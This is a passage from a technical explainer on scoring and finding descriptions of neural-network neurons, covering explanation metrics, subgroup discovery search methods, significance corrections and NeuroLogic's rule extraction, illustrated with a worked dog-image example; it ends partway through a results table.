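The two tests extend this example to real neurons. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds labels at random until there are twice as many. Oikarinen and colleagues put all scores on a common scale and counted the neurons for which each score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall by this much for over 90% of neurons in both tests. It also had to meet this standard on simulated neurons that fire exactly when a concept applies, using concepts that apply to anywhere from about half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

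The real units came from eight settings:

- The final layer of a vision transformer and a late hidden layer of a ResNet-50, both trained on the ImageNet object pictures.
- The final layer and a late hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a set of scenes.
- Two detectors of bird traits such as wing colour, one built into a network and one fitted to the outputs of the image model CLIP.
- The output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens, on 204,800 tokens of web text.

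The table covers 11 of the 18 measures and gives the average share of neurons whose score fell under each. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive input ranks above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Score | Labels deleted | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Purity | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
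| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| Area under the purity–completeness curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| AUC, predicting firing from the label | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| AUC, predicting the label from activation | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |

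None of the other seven passed, though Oikarinen and colleagues call two of them borderline. Most failures come from rare concepts. If a simulated neuron matches its concept perfectly, doubling the number of positive labels lowers F1 by a third and IoU by half, however rare the concept is. Accuracy falls only by the base rate, which is 0.01 percentage points for a concept found in one input in 10,000. Replacing the random changes with real subclasses and superclasses, such as a broader category of animal, gave similar results.

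The averages make IoU look somewhat better than it is. A hidden neuron has no known correct label, so for the two hidden layers the tests started from the class label with the highest IoU, which favors IoU. In the final layer of the Places365 network, F1 and IoU fell for only 56.8% of neurons after the deletions, possibly because the firing threshold was strict. Suppose a neuron fires on only 4 of a concept's 100 images, for an IoU of 0.04. Deleting half of the labels could leave 3 of those 4 images labelled, and IoU would then rise to 3/51, or 0.06, even though the label had become worse.

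The choice of inputs also affects whether a measure passes. Some researchers save money by scoring a sample made up half of the inputs that activate the neuron most and half of random ones. Correlation no longer passed on such samples, because it fell for only 60.3% of neurons when labels were added. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used a rank correlation on such samples to score labels for SAE features, and that measure failed both tests.

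Generated images create the opposite problem. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from a neuron's description and uses AUC and mean activation to measure how much more the neuron responds to them than to ordinary photographs. In the paper's check on output neurons of a ResNet-18, AUC averaged 0.98 for correct labels and 0.47 for random ones. But a random label is easier to detect than one that is too narrow, and both scores fail the test with deleted labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think a score that ignores missing labels suits this method, because some of the ordinary photographs show the concept without counting as examples of it. They still advise against relying on such a score alone.

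A score can pass the tests and still be poor, so Oikarinen and colleagues ran a second comparison on neurons with known concepts. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label and checked how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Averaged over ten settings, correlation came first with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), the area under the purity–completeness curve (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Purity alone had 0.80 and completeness alone 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues think F1 and IoU score lower because they need a threshold, which discards the strength of activations. In one network, adding 1 to every activation reduced cosine similarity's result almost to zero, even though this doesn't change what the neuron detects. Most of the neurons tested were in final layers, and hidden neurons may behave differently.

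Cost helps explain why many human studies measured only completeness, which requires labels only for the inputs on which the neuron fires. F1, IoU and correlation also require labels for other inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three people check every image in a standard test set would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label. Their raters were also wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appeared in 50 of 50,000 images, raters with that error rate would mark it as present in about 6,500 images that lack it and 43 that show it. The team cut the cost of a study with 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining ratings with a model's estimates.

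### Alternatives to a single score

Someone who can't choose a value for β may find it easier to set a minimum purity and then maximise completeness. Of the six formulas in the table, a minimum of 0.9 selects A AND B, 0.8 selects A AND NOT C, and 0.6 selects (A OR B) AND NOT C. However, a minimum can exclude a much more complete formula that falls just short of it. Raising the minimum from 0.81 to 0.82 rules out A AND NOT C and reduces completeness from 0.77 to 0.55.

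Christen and colleagues mention a similar rule that limits the share of non-members a classifier may accept, for example to 5%. In the dog example, that allows 45 wrongly accepted images, so A AND NOT C passes with 18 and (A OR B) AND NOT C narrowly fails with 48. Unlike a minimum purity, this limit doesn't depend on the base rate, so a classifier can meet it and still have very low purity when the target is rare. If only 10 in 1,000 images showed dogs, A AND NOT C would still meet the limit with a purity of 0.28.

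Limits can also select formulas that no F-beta would. A AND B AND NOT C covers 54 dogs and 2 other images. With that formula among the candidates, A AND B doesn't have the highest F-beta for any β, even though it is on the frontier. But A AND B is the purest formula over the three neurons with a completeness of at least 0.55, so it is the best choice for someone who needs that much completeness.

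Reporting the full trade-off curve leaves open how to weight purity against completeness. For a single neuron, the curve plots purity against completeness as the threshold is lowered step by step. For formulas, the Pareto frontier serves as the curve. If one neuron's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first neuron is better for any use, but curves often cross. The area under the curve reduces it to one number, which no longer shows where curves cross and includes thresholds that nobody would use. The frontier doesn't show how complicated each formula is, and neighbouring points on it may be formulas with little in common.

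None of these options shows how many inputs a result rests on. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a margin of error for a score measured on a random sample. With 95% confidence, the true value lies within this distance of the measured one:

√(ln 40 / 2*m*)

Here *m* is the number of inputs in the score's denominator, which is the cover for purity, the target set for completeness and the union for IoU. The union has 118 images for A AND NOT C and 105 for A AND B, so the margin is about 0.13 for both. Their IoU scores of 0.65 and 0.52 are therefore not clearly different. For a rare concept with a union of 12 inputs, the margin is 0.39. The margin also has to be larger when a search picks the best of many candidates. For A AND NOT C, it rises to 0.20 if the search considers all 256 sets of images that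 formulas over three neurons can cover. These margins are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

Formula length is a third quantity to trade off. A simple penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each predicate:

penalised score = score − λ × length

With β = 0.5, A AND B AND NOT C scores 0.833 and A AND B scores 0.809, so the third predicate is worth including only if λ is below about 0.025. Choosing λ, like choosing β, is a judgement, in this case about how much accuracy a reader would give up for a shorter formula. Oikarinen and colleagues note in their crowdsourcing paper that longer explanations are typically more accurate but harder to understand, and that they cost more to check because each concept needs its own labels.

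Their comparison of methods shows that combining several concepts doesn't always improve an explanation. They measured how well explanations correlated with neurons' activations, using a model's estimates of where each concept appears. For INVERT, a method that joins class names into formulas, the correlation rose from 0.19 with one name to 0.23 with several on a ResNet-50, but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on a vision transformer. INVERT chooses its formulas by AUC. Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best AUC on the data it searches, but it can lower a different score, such as this correlation.

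A penalised score also doesn't show whether a formula is accurate and long or less accurate and short, and it depends on how the formula is written. Geng and colleagues shortened a DNF formula from length 12 to length 6 without changing its cover, but the longer version gets twice the penalty.

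## How does subgroup discovery find a description?

With three neurons, a program can score all 256 sets of images that a formula can cover. A layer with thousands of neurons allows far too many formulas to score every one. Subgroup discovery is a data-mining method for searching through them. It looks for short descriptions of subsets of a dataset in which a chosen property, such as showing a dog, is unusually common.

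### Origins in data mining

Goldsmith, Boley and colleagues (2016), in *Uncovering structure-property relationships of materials by subgroup discovery*, trace subgroup discovery to the early 1990s, when large databases created a need for data exploration methods that gave human-readable results. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, credit it to Klösgen and Wrobel, who built on earlier work called "data surveying".

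Subgroup discovery describes only the part of the data that stands out, whereas a classifier has to label every input and is judged on the whole dataset. This helps when no single pattern holds everywhere. Goldsmith and colleagues sketch a case in which two properties of materials are negatively related across the whole dataset but positively related within each of two subgroups. In real data on 82 semiconductors, they found a description that uses only the sizes of the atoms' outer orbitals and gives the right crystal structure for 79.

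Clustering also produces groups, but it puts similar inputs together without a target set. Applied to the activations of an image network, it might separate indoor pictures from outdoor ones, but it wouldn't supply a formula for either group. Rule learning is more like subgroup discovery because it produces the same kind of formula, but its purpose is to predict the labels of new inputs. In *Robust subgroup discovery*, Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021) call subgroup discovery the exploratory counterpart of rule learning.

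### Data, language, quality and search

The data form a table with one row per input, one column per neuron and one column for the target. In the dog example, the table has 1,000 rows, three columns of activations and a column that marks the dogs.

The description language is the set of formulas that the search may return. Most methods allow only predicates joined by AND, up to a fixed length. If the columns contain numbers, the language also needs thresholds. Goldsmith and colleagues sort each column's values into clusters and place thresholds between neighbouring clusters. In *Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data* (2022), Arab, Lu and colleagues place them one standard deviation below and above the mean, so each unit's value is low, medium or high.

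The quality function gives each formula a score. Deviation from the base rate isn't enough by itself, because a formula that covers a single dog would win. Many methods therefore multiply it by a power of the coverage, which is the share of all inputs that the formula covers:

quality = coverage^*a* × (purity − base rate)

*Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) lists ½, 1 and 2 as common values of the exponent *a*. A larger exponent favours larger covers.

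| Formula | *a* = 0 | *a* = ½ | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.433 | 0.168 | 0.0650 | 0.0098 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.139 | 0.0480 | 0.0058 |
| A AND B | **0.817** | 0.200 | 0.0490 | 0.0029 |
| A OR B | 0.305 | 0.140 | 0.0640 | **0.0134** |
| A AND NOT C | 0.711 | **0.219** | 0.0675 | 0.0064 |
| (A OR B) AND NOT C | 0.528 | 0.190 | **0.0681** | 0.0088 |

Each exponent selects a different formula from the four on the frontier. The exponent ½ has a statistical meaning, since it ranks formulas by how many standard errors their purity lies above the base rate. Otherwise, choosing an exponent is like choosing β in F-beta. Yang and colleagues object that using any such score means accepting one trade-off, often implicitly. They would rather find the most unusual subgroup for each minimum level of coverage.

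The last part is the search itself, which decides which formulas to score and in what order.

### Weighted relative accuracy

With an exponent of 1, the quality function is weighted relative accuracy, or WRAcc. As before, *b* is the base rate, *c* is completeness and *f* is the share of non-members that the formula covers. Coverage times purity is the share of all inputs that are both covered and in the target set, which is *cb*. Coverage itself is *cb* + *f*(1 − *b*). So:

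WRAcc = coverage × purity − *b* × coverage

= *cb* − *b*(*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

= *b*(1 − *b*)(*c* − *f*)

Statisticians call *c* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. For a fixed class, *b*(1 − *b*) is the same for every formula, so WRAcc ranks formulas by the difference between the two rates. For A AND NOT C, the difference is 0.77 − 0.02 = 0.75, and multiplying by 0.1 × 0.9 gives a WRAcc of 0.0675.

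The highest possible WRAcc is *b*(1 − *b*), for a formula that covers the whole class and nothing else. This maximum is 0.25 for a class that makes up half the data but 0.09 for the dogs, so raw scores for different classes aren't comparable. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (Bach, 2024) divides WRAcc by this maximum, which gives *c* − *f*. The sum that Geng and colleagues use to choose a neuron's threshold equals 1 + *c* − *f*, so it selects the same threshold as WRAcc.

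(A OR B) AND NOT C has a higher WRAcc than A AND NOT C but a lower intersection over union (IoU), 0.55 against 0.65. The first formula covers 4 more dogs but makes 30 more mistakes (images without dogs). Each extra dog adds (1 − *b*)/1,000 to WRAcc and each extra mistake subtracts *b*/1,000, so one dog offsets nine mistakes. Four dogs offset 36, more than the 30 added. WRAcc rises whenever the added images contain a larger share of dogs than the dataset does. IoU rises only if the ratio of new dogs to new mistakes exceeds the current IoU, and 4/30, or 0.13, is far below 0.65.

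The difference grows as the target gets rarer. If only 1% of the images showed dogs, one dog would offset 99 mistakes, and adding a group of images in which 2% showed dogs would raise WRAcc. A search for a rare concept can therefore return a broad formula with very low purity. A smaller exponent or a minimum purity guards against this.

### Beam search on the dog example

Beam search builds formulas one predicate at a time and keeps only the best few at each length. The number it keeps is the width of the beam. Arab and colleagues use a version that starts with an empty description, which covers everything, and stops at a maximum length. Suppose that the search may join neurons with AND, OR and AND NOT, that the maximum length is three and that the width is 2:

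1. The single neurons score 0.065 (A), 0.048 (B) and −0.015 (C). The search keeps A and B.
2. Attaching a second neuron to A or B gives ten different formulas. The best are A AND NOT C, with 0.0675, and A OR B, with 0.064. Next come A OR C, with 0.0525, and then A AND B and B AND NOT C, with 0.049 each. The search keeps the first two.
3. The search attaches the remaining neuron to each. A AND NOT C leads to (A AND NOT C) OR B, with 0.0671, and two lower scores. A OR B leads to (A OR B) AND NOT C, with 0.0681, the highest score so far.

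With a width of 1, the search keeps only A and then only A AND NOT C. All three extensions of that formula score lower than its score of 0.0675, so the search returns it. The search misses the better formula because finding it requires keeping A OR B, which scores slightly less than A alone.

The result also depends on how the program updates the beam. In Bach's version, an old candidate stays in the beam until a better one replaces it. Under that rule, A (0.065) would keep A OR B (0.064) out of a beam of width 2, so the search would again miss (A OR B) AND NOT C within three predicates.

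A better formula would also cover the four images on which all three neurons fire, one of which shows a dog, raising WRAcc to 0.0687. No search that adds one predicate at a time can produce this cover, however wide its beam. If the last step uses AND, every covered image has to meet the last predicate, and if it uses OR, every image that meets the last predicate has to be covered. Neither condition holds here for any of the neurons or their negations.

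In return, beam search takes little compute. With 1,105 concepts, a beam of width 10 scores about 67,000 of the roughly 12 billion formulas up to length three.

The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), another heuristic that Bach tests, works on the activations themselves. It starts with all inputs. At each step, it tries removing a small share of them, such as the 5% with the weakest or the strongest activations on one neuron. It tries this for every neuron and makes the cut that leaves the set with the highest quality. It continues until few inputs remain, then returns the best set it found along the way. The search finds the thresholds, so nobody has to set them beforehand.

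Goldsmith and colleagues start from random conjunctions, favoring those that cover many inputs. They go through the conditions of each conjunction in random order and drop any whose removal doesn't lower the quality. After at least 10,000 starts, they select the best result. Repeated runs gave the same answers, but the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best possible description.

### Ruling out formulas with an upper bound

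An exact search does give that guarantee, and it can often do so without scoring every formula. Suppose the language allows only AND, with neurons or their negations as predicates. Adding a predicate to B can remove images but never add any. B covers 60 dogs, so the best imaginable extension keeps all 60 and removes everything else. Its WRAcc would be 60/1,000 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.054. Neuron A alone already has 0.065, so the search can discard every conjunction that contains B without scoring any of them. In general:

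highest WRAcc of any extension with AND = *b*(1 − *b*) × *c*

This is known as an optimistic estimate, and a search that uses one to discard whole families of formulas is called branch and bound.

Three neurons allow 26 conjunctions, since each neuron can appear, appear negated or be absent, and at least one must appear. The search first scores the six single predicates. The upper bounds are 0.054 for B, 0.0045 for C, 0.018 for NOT A and 0.036 for NOT B, all below 0.065, which rules out every conjunction containing any of them. Only A AND NOT C is left to score, so the search needs just seven evaluations to prove that it is the best of the 26.

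The bound fails when the search can use OR, because OR can add dogs. For instance, B OR A scores 0.064. A formula that grows only by OR has a different bound, *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*), because OR can't remove its existing mistakes. For B, that bound is 0.084, which rules out nothing. Exact search over mixed formulas therefore needs more elaborate bounds. Goldsmith and colleagues note that even for conjunctions, branch and bound takes exponential time in the worst case and works well only on some datasets.

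### What makes the search hard

If any formula is allowed, maximising WRAcc on the data at hand is easy. Each of the eight on-off patterns of A, B and C either lies in the cover or doesn't, and including one raises WRAcc exactly when its purity is above the base rate. Four patterns pass:

| Neurons that fire | Images | Dogs | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 56 | 54 | 0.96 |
| A only | 39 | 23 | 0.59 |
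| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B only | 34 | 4 | 0.12 |

Together they make up the cover with a WRAcc of 0.0687. But with hundreds of neurons, almost every image has its own pattern, so this method would list the dog images one by one. Requiring a short or simple formula prevents this but makes the search hard.

Bach proves that the search is NP-hard when the number of features in a description is limited, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Without a limit, one can check for a perfect conjunction, which covers the whole class and no other input, by joining all predicates that are true of the whole class and seeing whether any other input remains. With a limit of three, one must find three of these predicates that together exclude every other input. This is an instance of set cover, which is NP-hard in general. Bach proves the same for finding a second description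 that covers nearly the same inputs with different features.

Requiring a minimum coverage causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the goal is the purest set of at least 60 images. Taking the patterns in order of purity gives 56 images after the first pattern and 95 after the second, and the set of 95 has a purity of 0.81. Skipping the second pattern and taking the third gives 60 images with a purity of 0.92, which is the cover of A AND B. Yang and colleagues prove that making such choices is NP-hard in the worst case, by relating it to finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

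Their proof divides the data into regions, called atoms, within which the target is equally common throughout. The on-off patterns play the same role here. They show that for any minimum coverage, some best subgroup consists of whole atoms plus part of at most one other. A best subgroup is therefore usually an OR of several conjunctions, and a method that returns a single conjunction will generally miss it. Their program, AtomSD, learns a partition with a decision tree and then adds atoms greedily. It had the best average rank on 19 datasets across a wide range of minimum coverages. Those experiments used numerical targets rather than classes, so they are indirect evidence for a target like "dog".

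### Solvers, description length and gradients

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Bach wrote subgroup discovery as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and gave it to a general-purpose solver, which can prove that its answer is optimal given enough time. On 27 datasets, the heuristics found subgroups of similar quality, and the solver took 10 to 100 times as long. Stopping the solver early preserved much of the quality, but equally fast heuristics found better subgroups.

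The heuristics sometimes beat the solver on new data, because their scores dropped less between the search data and the held-out data. The solver's more thorough search had partly fitted noise. Limiting the number of features also reduced this overfitting, and descriptions with only a few features were nearly as good as unrestricted ones. These results favour a fast heuristic search for short formulas. A solver is still useful for adding unusual constraints or measuring how far a heuristic is from the optimum.

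Proença and colleagues tackle a different weakness, which is that the highest-scoring subgroups are often near copies of one another. Four of the six formulas in the dog example cover at least 77 of the same 100 dogs. Their method, SSD++, instead builds an ordered list, in which each input belongs to the first description that fits it. On a dataset of 101 animals, it produced this list:

1. No backbone: 18 animals, all insects or other invertebrates.
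2. Doesn't breathe air: 14 animals, 93% of them fish.
3. Has feathers: 20 animals, all birds.
4. Gives no milk: 8 animals, half reptiles and half amphibians.
5. Has no feathers: 41 animals, all mammals.

The fifth description works because the earlier entries have already removed the fish, which have no feathers either. Written as a standalone formula, it would have to include the negation of all four entries above it, so short entries can make a list look simpler than it is.

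SSD++ scores a list by its description length, the number of bits needed to write down the list and then use it to encode the labels. A more complicated list scores better only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the list. Finding the best list is NP-hard, so SSD++ uses beam search to find one description at a time and adds the one that saves the most bits. Proença and colleagues show that this saving amounts to a statistical test of the subgroup against the whole dataset, with a penalty for the number of candidates. On 54 datasets, SSD++ did better than earlier methods in quality, performance on new data and list length.

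A third approach replaces the search through separate formulas with gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of numbers that also trains neural networks. A hard threshold gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because moving it slightly usually changes no input's status. SyFlow, a method that Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, describe and build on, uses a soft condition instead. For an activation *x*, a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*, its value is:

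1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *l*)/*t*) + e^(−(*u* − *x*)/*t*))

The temperature *t* sets how soft the condition is. For example, with a lower threshold of 2.0 and no upper threshold, an activation of 2.5 gets a value of 0.73 at a temperature of 0.5, and an activation of 1.5 gets 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, the values are 0.993 and 0.007, so the condition is almost yes-or-no. SyFlow starts with a high temperature and lowers it during training.

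SyFlow joins conditions by taking their weighted harmonic mean, the kind of average that F1 uses for purity and completeness. This mean behaves like AND because one value near zero pulls the result close to zero. Training adjusts both the weights and the thresholds, and a condition whose weight reaches zero drops out of the formula. Users don't have to choose thresholds in advance, and the method works well with many features. But gradient descent can end at a formula that isn't the best, and it gives no bound on how much better another might be.

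Xu and Vreeken's own method, DiffSub, uses the same soft rules to find a subgroup within which two populations differ, rather than one that differs from the whole dataset. Its score multiplies the size of the subgroup in both populations by the difference between the populations within it, and subtracts a penalty if other features still affect the outcome there. In hospital data on COVID-19, ordinary subgroup discovery found patients under 74 without certain heart and vascular diseases, who died less often than others. DiffSub found a group of patients with diabetes in which men died much more often than women, though the group's overall death rate wasn't unusually high.

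The two populations can also be the errors of two models. On census data, DiffSub described a group in which a logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time and a more flexible model only 3%. The same approach could compare two neural networks, but the ordinary task is the right one for describing dogs with neurons. DiffSub finds only one subgroup per run, and its running time grows with the square of the number of inputs.

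### Why large searches find patterns in noise

A search picks the formula with the highest score, and part of that score may be luck. In the dog example, (A OR B) AND NOT C scores higher than A AND NOT C because of the 34 images on which only B fires. Four of them show dogs, while the base rate would give 3.4. If one of those four had shown a cat, A AND NOT C would have scored higher.

The risk grows with the number of candidates. According to *Divisi* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring subgroups, 100 features with two values each allow over 1.3 million conjunctions of up to three conditions. If none of these were related to the target, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 65,000 of them.

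Multiplying by coverage doesn't solve this, because it multiplies the noise too. Yang and colleagues simulated a subgroup that really differed from the background and covered 8% of the data, and a random sample that covered 15%. They scored both by coverage times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. When the real subgroup had 30 members, the random sample scored higher in more than 20% of trials.

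The simplest remedy is to search on one part of the data and score the chosen formula on another. Because the held-out inputs weren't used to choose the formula, the search doesn't bias its purity and completeness on them. But splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for both steps, which is a serious problem for a rare concept. And if someone tries many formulas on the held-out data and reports the best, its scores are biased again.

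The alternative is to demand stronger evidence, usually by limiting the family-wise error rate, the chance of reporting even one false pattern. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With a permitted rate of 5% and 1.3 million conjunctions, each conjunction would have to pass a test with an error rate of about 4 in 100 million. This is stricter than necessary, because many conjunctions cover nearly the same inputs and pass or fail together.

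Permutation tests take that overlap into account. They shuffle the labels among the inputs, which destroys any real connection, and rerun the whole search. The best score from each rerun shows how high a score can get by chance with this many candidates. A formula passes if it beats the best scores of 95% of the reruns. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) uses a related test to check subgroups after gradient descent has found them. The drawback is that a reliable 95% cut-off takes 1,000 to 10,000 reruns. With only ten, there is a 60% chance that all ten best scores fall below the true cut-off.

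Pellegrina and Vandin reduce this cost with few-shot resampling. They give every input a new random label, with the same base rate, and search for the highest WRAcc. They do this about ten times and take the average of the best scores, which is much easier to estimate than a 95% cut-off. They then add two margins that they derive mathematically. For *m* inputs, *r* relabelled datasets and a permitted error of δ, a formula passes if its WRAcc is at least:

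average best score + √(2*b*(1 − *b*) ln(4/δ) / *m*) + √(ln(4/δ) / (2*rm*))

This version treats the base rate as fixed and assumes that some formula covers at least that share of the inputs. Another version, with wider margins, allows the base rate to vary from sample to sample.

On 12 datasets, few-shot resampling ran about a hundred times faster than a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles. The permutation test didn't finish within ten days on six of the datasets. On the other six, the two methods agreed on all 5,000 highest-scoring patterns. Among the top 10,000, few-shot resampling accepted fewer than the permutation test on two datasets, though still more than 70%.

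The margins make the method conservative on small datasets. In the dog example, with ten relabelled datasets and an error of 5%, they add up to 0.043. Neuron B has a WRAcc of 0.048, so it would pass only if the average best score on random labels were at most 0.005. Yet half of the images that activate B show dogs, compared with 10% overall, a difference of almost 15 standard errors. With 10,000 images, the margins would shrink to 0.014 and B would pass easily.

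### Tests on the units of neural networks

Pellegrina and Vandin also tried their method on neurons. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 98.7% accuracy on 10,000 images it hadn't trained on. They recorded the activations of 676 neurons in its first layer on those images. The target set was the 21.6% of images that showed a 1 or a 7, which are digits made of straight lines. For each neuron, they looked for the most significant condition of the form "at least *t*" or "below *t*", where *t* could be any threshold, and they limited the family-wise error rate to 5%.

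Neurons along a vertical line in the middle of the image were significantly active for the digits 1 and 7. Neurons on either side were significantly inactive and formed two rounded shapes like the curves of the other digits. Pellegrina and Vandin point out that this pattern is hard to see in the average activations, and that a single fixed threshold for all neurons might hide it.

The test shows that the statistics work at this scale, but we learn little from it about formulas over neurons. Every description had only one condition, so none used AND or OR. The 676 neurons also apply the same small filter at different positions, which means the map mostly reflects where people draw their strokes. Significance also doesn't measure purity or completeness. With 10,000 images, the two margins come to 0.017, about a tenth of the highest possible WRAcc, so a neuron can pass while describing the digits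 poorly.

In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) did search for combinations of active units, in graph neural networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. A unit counts as active at a point of the graph when its activation there is above zero. A rule names several units in one layer, and it covers a graph if at least one point activates all of them. The target set is the graphs that the network puts in one class, whether or not that class is correct. In a toy example with four graphs, the rule "units 1 and 6 are active" covers both graphs in one class and neither of the other two, so its purity and completeness are both 1.

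Their quality function scores a rule by how surprising it is, given what the rules found so far imply, rather than by WRAcc. Each graph contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the units named in the rule would be active at the graph's most surprising point. In the toy example, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.34, 0.99 and 0.47, which gives a total of 3.13 bits. The search weighs this score against the length of the rule, uses upper bounds to discard weak branches, and updates the probabilities after each rule it finds. A rule that repeats an earlier one is then no longer surprising, so the search moves on to other graphs. This suits their aim of finding a small set of rules that covers all the network's decisions, rather than a single very pure rule.

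The rules still contain only numbered units, so Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe the points that activate each rule in a second step, for example with another round of subgroup discovery over readable properties of the graph. They also used the rules to identify the parts of a graph that explain each decision. They improved on earlier methods by up to 200% on fidelity, which measures how well such an explanation matches the network's behaviour.

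Arab and colleagues applied beam search to the units of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They used 202,599 photographs of faces, with gender or attractiveness as the target. Ordinary subgroup discovery can't do much with such images because a single pixel carries almost no information, while a unit may represent something like hair or age. During training, they repeatedly searched for the best subgroup and trained its units to correlate with the target. This can produce better subgroups, but the formulas then describe units trained to help find subgroups rather than units that a network had learned for some other task.

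## How can a formula over neurons describe a class?

NeuroLogic, Geng and colleagues' method, turns one layer of a trained classifier into a DNF formula for each class. It combines neurons, whereas the few-shot resampling experiment on handwritten digits tested them one at a time. NeuroLogic chooses neurons for a class and lists the patterns in which they fire. It then shortens the list and looks for a readable description of each neuron.

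### Choosing the neurons

For each neuron and class, NeuroLogic chooses the threshold that maximises a sum Geng and colleagues call "purity". This sum is 1 + *c* − *f*, where *c* is completeness and *f* is the share of non-members that pass the threshold. The *k* neurons with the highest sums for a class become its predicates.

For a fixed class, the sum ranks neurons in the same order as WRAcc. In the dog example, neuron A scores 0.80 + 0.92 = 1.72 and neuron B scores 0.60 + 0.93 = 1.53. Neuron C scores 0.83, but a threshold low enough for every image to pass would raise its sum to 1. With a fitted threshold, the sum therefore ranges from 1 for a useless neuron to 2 for a perfect one. The sum ignores the base rate, so a neuron can rank highly for a rare class and still have low precision.

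Ranking neurons separately can also discard useful ones. With *k* = 2, NeuroLogic would keep A and B and drop C, because it gives higher ranks to neurons that fire on the class and C is useful only for excluding images. But A AND NOT C has the highest F1 of any formula over the three neurons.

### From firing patterns to a rule

NeuroLogic next turns each firing pattern that occurs in the class into a clause. In the earlier example, one of the five inputs made all four predicates true, two made all but p4 true, and two made all but p3 true. These three patterns gave a rule of length 12.

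Such a rule always has a completeness of 1 on the data used to write it, but its purity depends on inputs from other classes, which are not used to write the clauses. Suppose three of those inputs also make all but p4 true. The rule covers them too, so its purity is 5/8, or 0.63.

More predicates would help separate the classes but make the rule longer and more fragile. Fifteen predicates allow 32,768 patterns, and a new member of the class whose pattern isn't on the list doesn't satisfy the rule. Completeness can therefore be well below 1 on new data.

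To shorten the rule, NeuroLogic trains a decision tree on the predicates. The tree tests one predicate at a time and sends each input down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which assigns a class. Each path to a leaf is an AND of its tests, and joining the paths that lead to the same class with OR gives a DNF formula.

The tree learns from inputs of all classes, unlike the list of patterns. With just the eight inputs above, it would need to test only p4. The three inputs with p4 true all belong to the class, and three of the five with p4 false don't. The rule "p4" makes two mistakes, while the full list made three. It is shorter than the list (length 1 instead of 12) and purer (1 instead of 0.63), but less complete (0.60 instead of 1). The tree also assigns a class to patterns that never occurred in the data, so a new input no longer has to match a listed pattern exactly.

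### Grounding the predicates

The shortened rule still consists of numbered neurons. For data with readable features, such as a patient's test results, NeuroLogic splits the members of the class into those for which a predicate is true and those for which it is false. It then searches for a formula over the features that separates the two groups, penalizing complexity. The formula may include conditions on sums or curves of several features, though a simple decision tree can also separate the groups.

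Both groups come from the same class, which is a weakness. If a neuron fires on the whole class, the second group is empty and the formula "always true" fits perfectly. That formula wouldn't explain why the neuron stays off for other classes.

For text, NeuroLogic masks one word at a time and checks whether a predicate changes from true to false. If it does, the method records the word and its place in the sentence, such as "*sad* near the end" or "*lost* after the subject". It ranks these pairs by how often masking the word flips the predicate, and gives more weight to rare words.

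### Agreement with the network and with the labels

A formula can describe either the images that show dogs or the images that the network classifies as dogs. These sets differ if the network makes mistakes. A formula's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the true label, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the network.

A rule's agreement with a network doesn't determine the rule's accuracy. Suppose a network with two classes is right on 90% of inputs and a rule agrees with it on 95%. If the network is right on all the inputs where they disagree, the rule's accuracy is 85%. If the network is wrong on all of them, the rule's accuracy is 95%. A rule meant to explain the network should repeat the network's mistakes, even though this lowers the rule's accuracy.

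Like accuracy, fidelity can be high even for a formula that covers nothing if the network rarely gives the answer in question.

Geng and colleagues measured both on four small benchmarks. XOR is an artificial dataset of 1,000 rows, each with ten random numbers and a label that depends on whether exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1. MB-ER and MB-HIST concern types of breast cancer, and MAGIC concerns gamma rays in simulated telescope images. They compared their method mainly with ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN, two earlier methods that extract rules layer by layer and rewrite them in terms of the network's inputs. Each cell gives accuracy, fidelity and the average number of clauses over five runs.

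| Dataset | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.8% / 91.4% / 87.0 | 96.7% / 92.4% / 3.6 | 89.6% / 90.3% / 10.8 |
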